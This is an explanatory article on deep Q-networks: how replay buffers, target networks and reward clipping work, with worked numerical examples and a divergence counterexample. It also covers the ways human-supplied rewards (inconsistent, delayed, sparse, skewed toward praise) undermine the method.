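# Deep Q-learning with replay buffers and target networks: how it works and how it fails when people supply the rewards

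## Learning from reward, and what changes when people supply it

A deep Q-network (DQN) is a computer program that learns by trial and error which action to take in each situation. It uses reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program gets a number (the reward) after each action instead of worked examples, and has to learn which behaviour earns the most reward. A neural network estimates how much reward each action will bring in the long run. A replay buffer, which stores past experience for reuse, and a target network, which is a delayed copy of the main network, keep the training steady. In a video game, the reward can be the score. In other tasks, a person often has to supply it, for example by pressing a button or picking the better of two video clips, and these rewards have faults that a game score doesn't have.

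### Five cells in a column

Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, works through a toy problem that illustrates most of the vocabulary. Five cells are arranged in a column. The agent, the program that acts, starts in one of the three middle cells (S1, S2 and S3, from top to bottom) and moves one cell up or down each turn. The cell it occupies is the state, and the move is the action. The agent receives a reward of 1 for entering the bottom cell and 0 for every other move, and play stops when it reaches either end. A full run is an episode, and a single step, recorded as state, action, reward and next state, is a transition. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state, and the best policy here is to go down every time.

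The return adds up the rewards from some moment onwards and shrinks the later ones by a discount factor γ (gamma), a number from 0 to 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, an agent that goes straight down from S1 collects rewards of 0, 0 and 1, so its return is 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.81. From S3, its return is 1.

The choice of γ affects how the agent ranks its moves. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts, so in S1 and S2 both moves have value 0. At γ = 1 delay does not reduce a reward's value, so in S2 going up first is as good as going down, because the agent can always turn round and collect the same reward of 1 later. Murphy also interprets γ as the assumption that the interaction will end at the next step with probability 1 − γ. On that reading, γ = 0.99 means looking roughly a hundred steps ahead.

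### Q-values and a single update

The Q-value of an action in a state, Q(s, a), is the estimated total discounted reward from taking that action and acting well afterwards. For the five cells with γ = 0.9, the correct Q-values for going down are 0.81 in S1, 0.9 in S2 and 1 in S3. For going up in the same states, they are 0, about 0.73 and 0.81. An agent with these six values can take the action with the larger value in each state and reach the reward by the shortest route without planning.

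The correct values satisfy a rule known as the Bellman optimality equation. In words: the value of an action is the reward it brings at once, plus the discounted value of the best action in whatever state comes next. In symbols, with s′ for the next state, a′ for an action there, and E for an average over next states in case chance plays a part:

Q\*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[ max over a′ of Q\*(s′, a′) ]

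Q-learning turns this equation into a procedure. The agent keeps a table with one entry for each pair of state and action, usually starting at zero, and after every transition it changes one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η · [ r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The first two terms in the brackets are the target. The whole bracket, target minus current value, is the temporal-difference (TD) error, and the learning rate η (eta) sets how much of that error the agent corrects with each update. If the move ended the episode, there is no future value to add, so the target is just r.

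With η = 0.5, γ = 0.9 and a table full of zeros, suppose the agent reaches S3 in the first episode and steps down. The reward, target and TD error are all 1, so the entry for "S3, down" rises from 0 to 0.5. In the next episode the agent steps down from S2 into S3. This step gives no reward, but the best entry for S3 is now 0.5, so the target is 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and the entry for "S2, down" rises from 0 to 0.225. Credit for the reward has moved back one cell, from S3 to S2. In Murphy's worked example, which uses a learning rate of 1, the three "down" entries are 1, 0.9 and 0.81 after three episodes.

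The second of those updates used one learned estimate as part of the target for another, which is called bootstrapping. The alternative is to wait until the episode ends and average the returns that actually occurred, which Murphy describes as safer but often much less efficient. Bootstrapping can spread errors from one estimate to another. If the 0.5 in S3 had come from someone pressing the wrong key, the next pass would have carried nearly half of it into S2.

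Q-learning is also off-policy, meaning that it learns about one policy from data that another policy produced. Agents normally take a random action now and then to find out what it does, but the "max" in the target uses the value of the best next action, whatever the agent did. So the transitions can come from anywhere, including older versions of the agent and the logs of an unrelated system. This is useful when a person has to produce every reward, because each judgment takes time and effort and the agent can learn from it many times.

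The tabular method is guaranteed to reach the correct values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate shrinks on a suitable schedule. The guarantee also requires that the average reward for a given action in a given state stay the same over time, which is not reliably true when people supply the rewards.

### Why a table is not enough

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal used a plain Q-learning agent in an early experiment where people taught a character to bake a cake in a simulated kitchen. The kitchen had about 10,000 states with two to seven actions in each, which a table can still handle. Images and text have far too many possible states for a table. A black-and-white image of ten by ten pixels can take 2¹⁰⁰ forms, about 10³⁰, and twenty words from a vocabulary of 10,000 can make 10⁸⁰ sequences. With inputs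 like these, an agent will almost never meet the same state twice, and a table holds no information about a state the agent hasn't visited, even if it closely resembles one the agent has visited.

Deep Q-learning replaces the table with a neural network that computes Q-values from pixels or words. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared TD error. Similar inputs then tend to get similar values, so experience in one state carries over to others. This makes the method usable on images, but it also causes problems, because a correction meant for one state now shifts the values of many others, including those used to compute the next targets, and the guarantee for tables no longer applies.

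### The forms that human reward takes

The update doesn't depend on where r comes from, so a person's judgment can replace a score. Researchers have tried many kinds of judgment. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) sorts the literature along nine dimensions. Perhaps the most useful is whether the person gives the feedback deliberately or the system has to infer it from what the person was doing anyway.

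Button presses are the simplest form of deliberate feedback. *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2020) describes *TAMER*, an early system modelled on clicker training for animals, which learned from button presses with no other reward. In the cake experiment, people dragged a bar with the mouse to send any value from −1 to 1. Success labels are coarser, since each one judges a whole attempt. Comparisons require even less precision, because a person only watches two clips of behaviour and says which is better. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) counts comparisons among the most common types of feedback. A choice between clips isn't a number, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to assign numbers consistent with the choices. The reward model then supplies rewards in place of the person. (Language models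 learn from comparisons too, but mostly through policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly to make well-rewarded outputs more probable, rather than choosing actions by their Q-values.) With corrections, the person starts from a flawed attempt and supplies a better one. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) gives the examples of pushing a robot into the right position and naming a better action.

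Inferred rewards require no extra effort from the person. Software can map facial reactions to reward values, as the *EMPATHIC* system does, or classify a written remark as −1, 0 or +1 by its sentiment. Rewards can also be inferred from clicks and visits. In Murphy's example of online advertising, the state is the page on the user's screen, the action is the choice of advertisement, and the reward is a click.

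### How human reward differs from a game score

A score is exact and immediate, and the same event always has the same effect on it. Human reward differs from a score in at least six ways.

People sometimes rate the same thing differently on different days. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found an annotator who had rated a chatbot's stock reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. That is an extreme case, but when the same person in that dataset rated two near-identical items, the ratings differed by 15 points or more about a fifth of the time. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people who compared the same two chatbot answers again chose the same one in 68% of 75 cases.

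Errors of this kind do more harm if they don't average out, and Ghafouri and colleagues argue that they don't. In a second dataset, the less consistent half of the annotators rated content about 13 points less harmful than the more consistent half did. Part of this gap could be a ceiling effect, since someone who marks nearly everything as very harmful has little room to be inconsistent. But if the bias is real, hiring more annotators of the same sort won't remove it.

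Human reward also arrives late. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) puts the usual lag from reaction time at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. Their robot made a decision every 33 milliseconds, so a button press would land between 6 and 24 decisions after the one it was about. Shifting all feedback back by a fixed amount helps with the typical case but not with rewards that come early. In the cake experiment, 15 of the 18 people rewarded the bowl or the tray while it sat empty on the shelf, apparently to tell the agent what to pick up next, but Q-learning has no way to treat a reward as advice about a future action.

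Most of the time people give no signal. In *UXBench*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found 65 clicks on the "dislike" button in 40,000 sessions with a Chinese AI assistant. They also counted 10,337 cases of users repeating a question and 4,773 of users rephrasing one, which suggests that many dissatisfied users never clicked the button. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports that users of a coding assistant gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on roughly 0.6% of turns. Silence might mean that the user approves, doesn't care or has left. Metz and colleagues note that designers can interpret it as agreement where feedback is optional. The update requires some value of r, so recording every silence as 0 also interprets it.

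When people do respond, they often give more praise than punishment. In the cake experiment, 69.8% of rewards were positive, and most participants already favored positive rewards in the first quarter of training, well before the agent had done much to deserve them. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people wanted to encourage the learner, or gave up on punishment because the agent didn't visibly react to it.

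How a system collects feedback also affects the answers people give. In *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026), people sorted crates in virtual reality beside a robot and judged whether it kept enough distance. Their answers were 93% positive when the system prompted them and 78% positive when they chose when to answer. They gave fewer answers when they chose the timing, about five per person compared with nine, but those answers matched much more closely how safe they later said they had felt. The prompts appeared just as a crate reached the conveyor belt, so some of the extra positive answers may have been responses to the completed task rather than to the robot's distance.

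The reward depends on what the learner has been doing lately as well as on the action in front of the person. MacGlashan and colleagues showed this with a virtual dog that had to reach a goal without crossing forbidden cells. Participants first watched the dog behave badly, passably or well for two episodes. In the third episode every dog took the same, middling route, and participants rated its first step on a scale from −50 to 50. After a bad dog the average rating was +9.8. After a passable dog it was −18.3, and after a good one −10.8. The same step from the same cell earned praise or punishment according to the dog's history. (These negative averages also show that the lean towards praise isn't a constant.)

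MacGlashan and colleagues propose that people are in effect reporting an advantage, meaning how much better an action is than the learner's current habit:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the average value of the state under the learner's current policy, and Q(s, a) assumes that this policy continues after the action. Once the learner consistently takes the good action, the two terms become equal and the praise fades to zero. A sensible teacher would let praise fade in this way, but a Q-learner that stores the zero as an ordinary reward will lower its value estimate for the correct action.

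*TAMER* is based on a different interpretation of human feedback, which *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) describes. In this interpretation, people already consider an action's future consequences when they rate it, and they judge it against a fixed ideal. If so, their feedback is closer to a Q-value than to a reward, and a Q-learner that adds the discounted value of the next state to it counts the future twice.

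Finally, a person's standard shifts, which differs from a slip because the person may mean both answers. One annotator in Ghafouri and colleagues' data rated a chatbot's neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. The reply can seem balanced or evasive, and the annotator's impression may vary from day to day. Of 44 cases in which a person rated identical material inconsistently, Ghafouri and colleagues attributed 14 to judgments made up on the spot and 25 to people having no real opinion to report. They classified the cases by their own reading and included only conflicting ratings, so these figures don't show how common either problem is in ratings generally.

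How much people reward also changes over a session, and the direction is hard to predict. Thomaz and colleagues found that their participants, whom they had expected to tire, gave more rewards per action as training went on because they realized it was helping. In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the amount of feedback rose early and then dropped sharply. These changes are awkward for a method that learns from stored transitions, because a reward from the first hour stays in the buffer with its old value even after the person who gave it wants something else.

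## The deep Q-network on Atari games, step by step

Q-learning and experience replay both long predate DQN. Christopher Watkins introduced Q-learning in 1989, and Long-Ji Lin described experience replay, the reuse of stored transitions, in 1992. Neural networks had also had one big success by then, Gerald Tesauro's *TD-Gammon* (1992), which learned to play backgammon about as well as the best humans, mostly by playing against itself. According to *DQN and Atari Games* (Parr, 2025), people then spent 20 years trying to repeat this in other domains and often got bad policies or weights that went to infinity. Most of the field went back to simpler linear models.

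*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) combined Q-learning, replay and a large image-processing network, and trained the resulting system on seven games for the Atari 2600, an early home console. The system beat an expert human on three of them (168 points to 31 on Breakout, for example) and lost badly on others (1,705 to 28,010 on Seaquest). The network being trained also produced its own targets. The version that people now call "DQN" appeared in *Nature*, in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015). This version added a separate target network and a limit on the size of each error, used a larger network, trained five times as long and was run on 49 games.

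### From the screen to an action

An Atari game produces 60 colour images a second, each 210 by 160 pixels. For each pixel, the program takes the larger value from the current frame and the one before, because some games draw certain objects only on every other frame. It then keeps only the brightness and rescales the image to 84 by 84. The state given to the network is the last four of these images stacked together, since a single image doesn't show which way a ball is moving.

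The agent chooses an action on every fourth frame and repeats it for the next three. In *Implementing the Deep Q-Network*, Roderick, MacGlashan and Tellex (2017), who rebuilt the system and read the original code, point out that the stack holds the last four frames the agent received, without the skipped frames between them, so it covers about a fifth of a second of play.

The network's first three layers are convolutional, meaning that they slide small filters across the image and record how strongly each patch matches. They have 32, 64 and 64 filters. A layer of 512 units follows, then an output layer with one Q-value for each action the game allows (between 4 and 18). Some earlier designs took the action as an input, so the program had to run the network once per action to find the best one. Here a single run gives all the Q-values for a state, which saves a lot of computing because choosing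 an action and computing the target both require a maximum over actions.

The agent chooses actions using a rule called ε-greedy (epsilon-greedy). With probability ε it acts at random, and otherwise it takes the action with the largest Q-value. During training, ε falls steadily from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames and then stays at 0.1, so the agent still chooses one action in ten at random until training ends.

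### From a stored transition to an update

After each action the program stores the transition in the replay buffer, along with a flag that records whether the episode ended. The buffer keeps the latest million transitions and overwrites the oldest. Every fourth action, the program draws 32 transitions uniformly at random and updates the network on this minibatch.

Write θ (theta) for the weights of the online network and θ⁻ for the weights of the target network. The target for each transition is

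y = r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′; θ⁻)

or simply y = r if the episode ended there. The loss is the average squared TD error over the minibatch:

L(θ) = average of [ y − Q(s, a; θ) ]²

and for each transition the weights move by

θ ← θ + η · [ y − Q(s, a; θ) ] · ∇Q(s, a; θ)

where ∇Q, the gradient, lists how much the Q-value would change if each weight changed slightly. (The factor of 2 from the square disappears into the learning rate η. The published system also used RMSProp, a standard method that adapts the step size for each weight.)

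This update treats y as a fixed number, although y was computed from an earlier version of the same weights and will change at the next copy. If the update accounted for that dependence, it could also reduce the error by moving the value of the next state towards the value of the current one, and a bad estimate of the current state would then worsen a good estimate of the next. Ignoring the dependence avoids this, but the loss that the program is minimising changes after every copy, whereas the targets in ordinary supervised learning stay fixed.

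In outline, the whole algorithm looks like this:

```
give the online network random weights θ; copy them to θ⁻
play 50,000 random steps to start filling the buffer
for every step of play:
    with probability ε, take a random action a
    otherwise, take the action a with the largest Q(s, a; θ)
    observe the reward r and the next state s′
    clip r to between −1 and 1
    store (s, a, r, s′, ended?) in the buffer
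    at every 4th step:
        draw 32 transitions at random from the buffer
        for each one:
            if the episode ended:  y = r
            otherwise:  y = r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′; θ⁻)
            error = y − Q(s, a; θ), clipped to between −1 and 1
        change θ to reduce the errors
    after every 10,000 updates:
        θ⁻ = θ
```

The published settings were the same for all 49 games:

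| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Replay buffer | 1,000,000 transitions |
| Minibatch | 32 transitions |
| Actions between updates | 4 |
| Updates between copies to the target network | 10,000 |
| Discount factor γ | 0.99 |
| ε | 1.0 falling to 0.1 over the first million frames |
| Length of training | 50 million frames |

Mnih and colleagues found these values by an informal search on five games. A "frame" in their totals must mean one that the agent acted on, because they equate 50 million frames with about 38 days of play, which is correct only if each represents four frames of the game. The unit of the copy interval is also easy to misread. *Paused Agent Replay Refresh* (2022) interprets the interval as 10,000 network updates, with four actions between updates. On that reading, the program makes a copy every 40,000 actions, or 44 minutes of play, and a full run has 12.5 million updates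 and 1,250 copies.

### Two entries from one minibatch

In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Suppose that one of the 32 transitions records a move to the left during which the ball knocked out a brick, so the reward is 1. The program runs the target network on the next state and gets 17.0, 17.1, 17.3 and 16.8 for the four possible actions. The largest is 17.3, so

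y = 1 + 0.99 × 17.3 = 18.127

If the online network currently gives the recorded move a value of 17.6, the TD error is 0.527, and the update raises that value a little. The values of the other three actions in that state have no error of their own. They move only because they share most of their weights with the one that does. (These figures are made up, but they are on the right scale. Mnih and colleagues show a Breakout game in which the predicted value is about 17 while the agent clears the lowest bricks, 21 when the ball is about to break through the wall, and above 23 once it has.)

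Another transition in the batch might record a missed ball. Breakout deducts no points for this, so the reward is 0, and the flag marks the end of the episode. The target is therefore 0, regardless of the target network's estimate for the next screen. If the online network had valued the move at 16, the TD error is −16, which the program clips to −1. This very large error therefore changes the weights only about twice as much as the small one above. Mnih and colleagues found that clipping made training more stable, since one surprising transition can't change the network too much.

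The flag matters a great deal here because Breakout gives the player several balls, and the real game continues after a miss. If the program also let the episode continue, the next state would be a fresh ball in front of the same wall, worth perhaps 16.5, and the target would be 0.99 × 16.5 ≈ 16.3. Missing the ball would then look harmless. The original system avoided this by treating every lost life as the end of an episode during training. Roderick and colleagues compared training with and without this rule. On Breakout, the agent trained with the rule learned much faster. The agent trained without it reached similar scores about halfway through training, but its scores varied much more. On Seaquest, a more complicated game, the agent trained with the rule stayed well ahead throughout.

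They also note that the rule gives the agent strong extra information that a robot in the real world wouldn't have. The original paper describes its agent as "receiving only the pixels and the game score", but the agent's designers also decided which events should end an episode. Because the method sets all future value to zero when an episode ends, ending one works much like a penalty.

### What replay does and what it costs

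A transition stays in the full buffer for a million steps. The program makes 250,000 updates in that time and draws 32 transitions for each, so it uses each transition eight times on average. When a person supplies the rewards, the program also trains on a reward entered by accident eight times on average.

Lin used replay mainly because reusing experiences passes rewards back to earlier states faster. DQN also needs replay because consecutive frames of a game are nearly identical. A network trained on them in order would make many updates in a row in the same direction and lose what it had learned about other situations. DQN instead draws at random from a million stored transitions, about 18 hours of play, so each update mixes many situations.

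The agent's behaviour also affects what data it gets. Mnih and colleagues give the example of an agent whose best action is currently to move left, so most of its new data comes from the left side of the screen. If an update makes moving right look better, most of the new data comes from the right side instead, and the network can swing back and forth or settle on a bad policy. A large buffer mixes data from many past policies, so the training data changes only slowly.

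The drawback of this averaging is that the network learns from old data. In a full buffer, the typical transition is half a million steps old, and the network has had 125,000 updates since. Q-learning can use data from other policies, which is the reason Mnih and colleagues give for choosing it. But off-policy learning, bootstrapping and a neural network's shared weights can together make Q-values diverge. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (2018) notes that DQN combines all three, but counts it among the methods that succeed anyway. Roderick and colleagues point out that updating only at every fourth step helps a bit, because more new data enters the buffer between updates and its contents stay closer to the current policy's behavior.

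Uniform sampling is also crude, because a transition in which the agent discovers something important is as likely to be drawn as one in which nothing happens. The buffer also drops both at the same age. Mnih and colleagues pointed out these limitations, and a later variant, prioritised replay, draws transitions with large TD errors more often.

### Why the targets come from an old copy

Replay deals with the similarity between samples. Silver's *Tutorial* describes the other problem, which is that the targets move. Updating the value of one screen also shifts the value of the next, nearly identical screen, and the target includes that value.

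For example, suppose a transition has a reward of 1 and the network can't tell its two screens apart, so both always have the same value, currently 10. The target is 1 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.9, and the error is 0.9. An update that closes half the gap raises the value to 10.45. If the target comes from the same network, it also rises, to about 11.35, and the error is still almost 0.9. Repeated updates on this transition would push the value toward 100, the only solution of Q = 1 + 0.99 × Q. If the target comes from a frozen copy, it stays at 10.9, and the error halves with each update until the value settles there.

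After the next copy, the value starts climbing again, this time towards a target of 1 + 0.99 × 10.9 ≈ 11.8. So the target network slows this kind of runaway growth but doesn't remove its cause. The delay helps because the program makes 10,000 updates between copies, on 320,000 sampled transitions, and many of those will pull the value back towards something sensible (for instance, because they show that the reward doesn't repeat). The theory of divergence covers whether they always do.

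Updating the target less often also slows learning. In the five-cell column, credit for the reward moved back one cell per episode. With a table of values and a frozen copy, it would move back one cell per copy, because the targets contain only immediate rewards before the first copy, rewards up to two steps away after it, and so on. At the Atari settings, a reward 100 steps in the future would need 99 copies, or about three days of play, to affect the current value. Shared weights make this much faster in practice, since an update for one screen also changes the values of similar screens without waiting for a copy. Still, an hour of live training at these settings would include just one copy, so a system that learns from a person in real time would need a much shorter interval between copies.

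The periodic replacement of all the weights is a hard update. The alternative is a soft update, where the target network moves a small fraction τ (tau) of the way towards the online network after every update:

θ⁻ ← (1 − τ) · θ⁻ + τ · θ

The publisher Packt describes both kinds in its teaching material and calls hard copies every few thousand steps "widely used". With τ = 0.001, the target network closes half of any gap in about 700 updates. At τ = 1 it would be identical to the online network, which is the same as having no target network. (The same letter has another meaning in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015), which proposed a correction for overestimation. There τ is the number of steps between hard copies.)

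With hard copies, the online network's targets stay fixed between copies, then all jump at once. Soft updates avoid the jump, but the targets drift constantly. The two methods can have about the same delay. For example, a hard copy made every 10,000 updates is 5,000 updates old on average, which is roughly the average lag of soft updates with τ = 0.0002.

### Clipped rewards

Some Atari games award a single point for an event and others award hundreds. Without clipping, the TD errors would differ by similar factors, and a learning rate that suited one game would be far too large or too small for another. So during training Mnih and colleagues clipped positive rewards at 1 and negative rewards at −1, and left zero rewards unchanged. They used the unclipped scores only to evaluate the agents.

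Clipping puts a ceiling on the correct Q-values. The best conceivable outcome is a reward of 1 at every step for ever, which has the return

G = 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³ + …

Multiplying this by 0.99 gives the same series without its first term, so G − 0.99G = 1 and G = 100. Similarly, no return can be lower than −100. In general the limit is 1 / (1 − γ), so with γ = 0.9 it would be 10. The network's output layer can produce any number, so the limit is useful for catching errors, such as a Q-value of 150 when γ = 0.99.

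Clipping removes all information about the size of a reward. In Ms. Pac-Man, eating a dot scores 10 points and eating a ghost scores at least 200, but after clipping each is worth 1. An agent that maximises the clipped total gains more from eating two dots than one ghost. It learns to score often, which in many games is close enough to scoring highly. Mnih and colleagues acknowledge that losing information about reward size could hurt performance.

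For whole-number scores, clipping rewards at −1 and 1 gives the same result as replacing each reward by its sign. The 2015 paper describes clipping, while the 2013 paper describes using the sign ("fixed all positive rewards to be 1"). With human ratings the difference can be large. A lukewarm 0.2 from the sliding bar in the cake experiment would stay 0.2 under clipping, but using the sign would turn it into full approval. On a scale from −50 to 50, like the one for the virtual dog, either rule would reduce nearly every rating to plain approval or disapproval, though with clipping the designer could avoid this by dividing the ratings by 50 first. Clipping also limits the damage that one absurd rating can do.

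### Removing the parts one at a time

To find out how much replay and the target network contributed, Mnih and colleagues trained agents on five games with each part switched on or off. This kind of experiment is called an ablation. They ran every combination for 10 million frames, a fifth of the normal length, at three learning rates, and reported the highest average score that each reached in regular tests. Parr reproduces the scores, rounded to whole points:

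| Game | Neither | Target network only | Replay only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 3 | 10 | 241 | 317 |
| Enduro | 29 | 142 | 831 | 1,006 |
| River Raid | 1,453 | 2,868 | 4,103 | 7,447 |
| Seaquest | 276 | 1,003 | 823 | 2,894 |
| Space Invaders | 302 | 373 | 826 | 1,089 |

The agent's Breakout score depends almost entirely on replay. Without replay, the agent scores 10 with a target network and 3 without one, while random play scored a little over 1 in the 2013 tests. Removing only the target network lowers the full score by about a quarter. The results look broadly similar for Space Invaders and the racing game Enduro, where replay alone gets the agent to about 80% of the full score.

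Replay alone does less well on River Raid and Seaquest, where it reaches 55% and 28% of the full score. On Seaquest, the target network alone does slightly better than replay alone, at 35%, and adding the second part to either one roughly triples the score. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* singles out replay as critical and says that disabling it "caused a severe deterioration in performance". That holds for all five games, but the Seaquest results are a reason not to treat the target network as a minor extra.

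The exact figures call for caution, partly because the researchers had tuned the other settings for the complete system. Three of these five games were among the ones they had tuned on, so the reduced versions may have been at a disadvantage. Chance also has a large effect. Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained groups of five Breakout agents that were identical except for one source of randomness, such as which transitions the program drew from the buffer, and found that a single source could change the scores substantially. Luck could easily explain the gap between 1,003 and 823 on Seaquest, but the gap between 10 and 241 on Breakout is much too large for that.

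### The result over 49 games

With both parts in place and the full 50 million frames, DQN beat the best earlier reinforcement learning methods on 43 of the 49 games. To compare it with a person, Mnih and colleagues put every score on a scale where random play is 0% and a professional games tester is 100%:

100 × (DQN score − random score) / (human score − random score)

DQN scored above 75% on 29 games, which was the paper's threshold for human level or better. It scored several times the human's result on Breakout, Boxing and Video Pinball, and it did worst on Montezuma's Revenge, a game that needs long plans. On Breakout it learned to dig a tunnel through the side of the wall so that the ball bounces around behind it.

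The comparisons with people and earlier programs aren't entirely even. The tester practiced each game for about two hours, and the agent for 38 days. Machado points out in lecture slides that DQN also had much more data than the earlier programs, was evaluated differently, and used knowledge they didn't have, including the signal for lost lives. Still, a lead on 43 games would be hard to explain by those differences alone.

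The scores also come from the best point in each training run, because DQN doesn't improve steadily. Roderick and colleagues describe Breakout agents that averaged over 400 points and then, after more training, only around 200. The original researchers dealt with this by saving the weights that had done best in tests. When Roderick and colleagues did the same with their own version, they scored 339 on Breakout against the original 401, 6,309 on Seaquest against 5,286, and nearly the same on Pong.

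Part of the explanation is that the agent learns values and derives its policy from them. Suppose the correct Q-values of two actions are 2 and 3, and the network estimates them at 0 and 1. Both estimates are off by 2, but the agent picks the right action. Training then corrects the first estimate to 2 and leaves the second at 1. The network is now more accurate, but the agent picks the wrong action. In many Atari states, the correct values are very close together because a single move rarely makes much difference, so small errors can change the agent's choice.

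Later agents have surpassed DQN at playing games. One descendant, Agent57, was the first to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games of a larger Atari set, though it needed nearly 80 billion frames. According to Parr, the most popular method in deep reinforcement learning by late 2025 was PPO, which trains a policy directly alongside a value estimate. Parr also notes that replay, target networks and related techniques did not guarantee stability.

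## A two-state example in which the values diverge

In 1997 John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy published an example in which bootstrapped values grow without limit even though every reward is zero. It has two states and one weight, so a reader can do the calculation by hand, with and without a target network.

### One weight and two states

The agent starts in the first state and always moves to the second. On each step after that, the episode ends with a small probability p, and otherwise the agent stays in the second state. Each state has only one action, so the target does not include a maximum over actions. Since all rewards are zero, the correct value of both states is zero.

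This example uses a single weight, w, instead of a neural network. Each state has a fixed number, called its feature, and its estimated value is that number times w. The features are 1 and 2, so the estimates are w for the first state and 2w for the second. Setting w = 0 gives the correct value, zero, for both states.

Suppose that training uses only transitions out of the first state. The target is γ · 2w, the current estimate is w, and the update with learning rate η is

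w ← w + η · (2γ − 1) · w

If γ is above 1/2, the bracket is positive and every update moves w further from zero. With γ = 0.99 and η = 0.1, w grows by 9.8% per update, so a weight that starts at 1 passes 10,000 after 99 updates. Raising the value by 1 raises the target by 1.98, so the error grows with the estimate without limit. In the earlier case of two screens that the network couldn't tell apart, the same increase raised the target by only 0.99, so the value had a ceiling.

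Transitions out of the second state have the opposite effect. If we ignore p, the target is again 2γw, but the estimate is 2w and the gradient is 2, so the update is

w ← w − η · 4(1 − γ) · w

This always shrinks w, but by only 0.4% per update at the same settings. Training equally on both states adds the two effects together:

w ← w + η · (6γ − 5) · w

Now w diverges if γ is above 5/6. In *TD Convergence*, Asadi, Sabach and colleagues (2023) include the chance p that the second state ends the episode and get a threshold of 5/(6 − 4p). At γ = 0.99, that state would have to end the episode about 24% of the time to prevent divergence.

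On-policy training, which uses each state as often as the agent actually visits it, avoids the problem. An episode passes through the first state once and spends 1/p steps in the second on average, or 100 steps if p = 0.01. Over a whole episode, the factor multiplying ηw is

(2γ − 1) − 4γ − 4(1 − γ)/p

which is negative for every γ between 0 and 1 and every p. The second state gets enough corrections to cancel the harm done by the first.

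The mix of updates doesn't have to match the agent's visits exactly. Under the general condition that Asadi and colleagues derive, w converges at γ = 0.99 as long as the first state gets less than about 4% of the updates (again ignoring p). This includes training on the second state alone, since those updates always shrink w.

This example matters for human feedback because its rewards are all correct, so more careful ratings wouldn't stop the values from diverging. The divergence comes from the mix of transitions the program trains on. If a system kept only the steps that people rated, their choice of when to respond would determine that mix.

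### The deadly triad

The values diverge because the example combines function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto call this combination the "deadly triad" in the 2018 edition of their textbook on reinforcement learning. Function approximation means computing values from shared weights instead of storing each one separately.

Removing function approximation, bootstrapping or off-policy training stops the runaway growth in this example. With a table, updating the first state's value would not change the second's. With complete returns instead of bootstrapped targets, every target would be zero and w would shrink. On-policy training works for the reason given above. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) uses the distinction between on-policy and off-policy training to explain the early success of *TD-Gammon*, which bootstrapped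 and used a neural network but learned from games played by the policy it was evaluating.

The survey contrasts *TD-Gammon* with an older and better-known counterexample that Leemon Baird published in 1995. The program is learning the values of a policy that leads from each of five outer states to a sixth, but training samples all six equally often. That policy would spend nearly all its time in the sixth state, so the sixth state gets far too few corrections, much like the second state in the smaller example.

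As a remedy, Baird also proposed accounting for the target's dependence on the weights and reducing the squared error directly. For the first of our two states, the error is (2γ − 1)w, and a small step that reduces its square always brings w closer to zero. But in general this method converges to a different solution from Q-learning's. It can also worsen good estimates of later states, a problem DQN avoids by treating its targets as fixed.

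### Adding a target network

Let w⁻ be the target network's copy of the weight. Between copies, the target for both states stays at 2γw⁻, so training is an ordinary regression. With equal training and enough updates, w reaches the value that minimises

(2γw⁻ − w)² + (2γw⁻ − 2w)²

Setting the derivative to zero gives 5w = 6γw⁻, so

w = (6γ/5) · w⁻

At γ = 0.99, each copy multiplies the weight by 1.188. Fitting the first state alone would set w to 1.98w⁻, and fitting the second alone would set it to 0.99w⁻. The second state counts four times as much in the joint fit because its feature is twice as large, but the fitted weight is still above w⁻.

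The threshold for divergence is still γ = 5/6, but the growth is much slower. Without a target network and with η = 0.1, two rounds of updates on both states would increase w by more than 18.8%. With a target network, w grows by at most 18.8% per copy, however many updates the program makes in between. It still doubles about every four copies and reaches 30 million times its original size after 100. A full Atari run had 1,250 copies. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* also reports that the copying period slows the divergence in this example but doesn't prevent it.

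Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, shows why waiting longer between copies of the weights doesn't help. If the program finishes each regression before it copies the weights, the method is identical to fitted value iteration, an older method that solves a series of regressions and uses each solution to compute the next targets. If that series diverges, so does learning with a target network. Kang works through a version of the example in which the second state never ends and 99% of the data comes from the first, and concludes that "target stabilization does not rescue it".

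A ridge penalty does restore convergence. This adds λw² to the loss, which makes large weights costly. The solution of the regression becomes

w = 6γ/(5 + λ) · w⁻

and the weight shrinks at every copy if λ is above 6γ − 5, which is 0.94 at γ = 0.99. With λ = 2, each copy multiplies w by 0.85.

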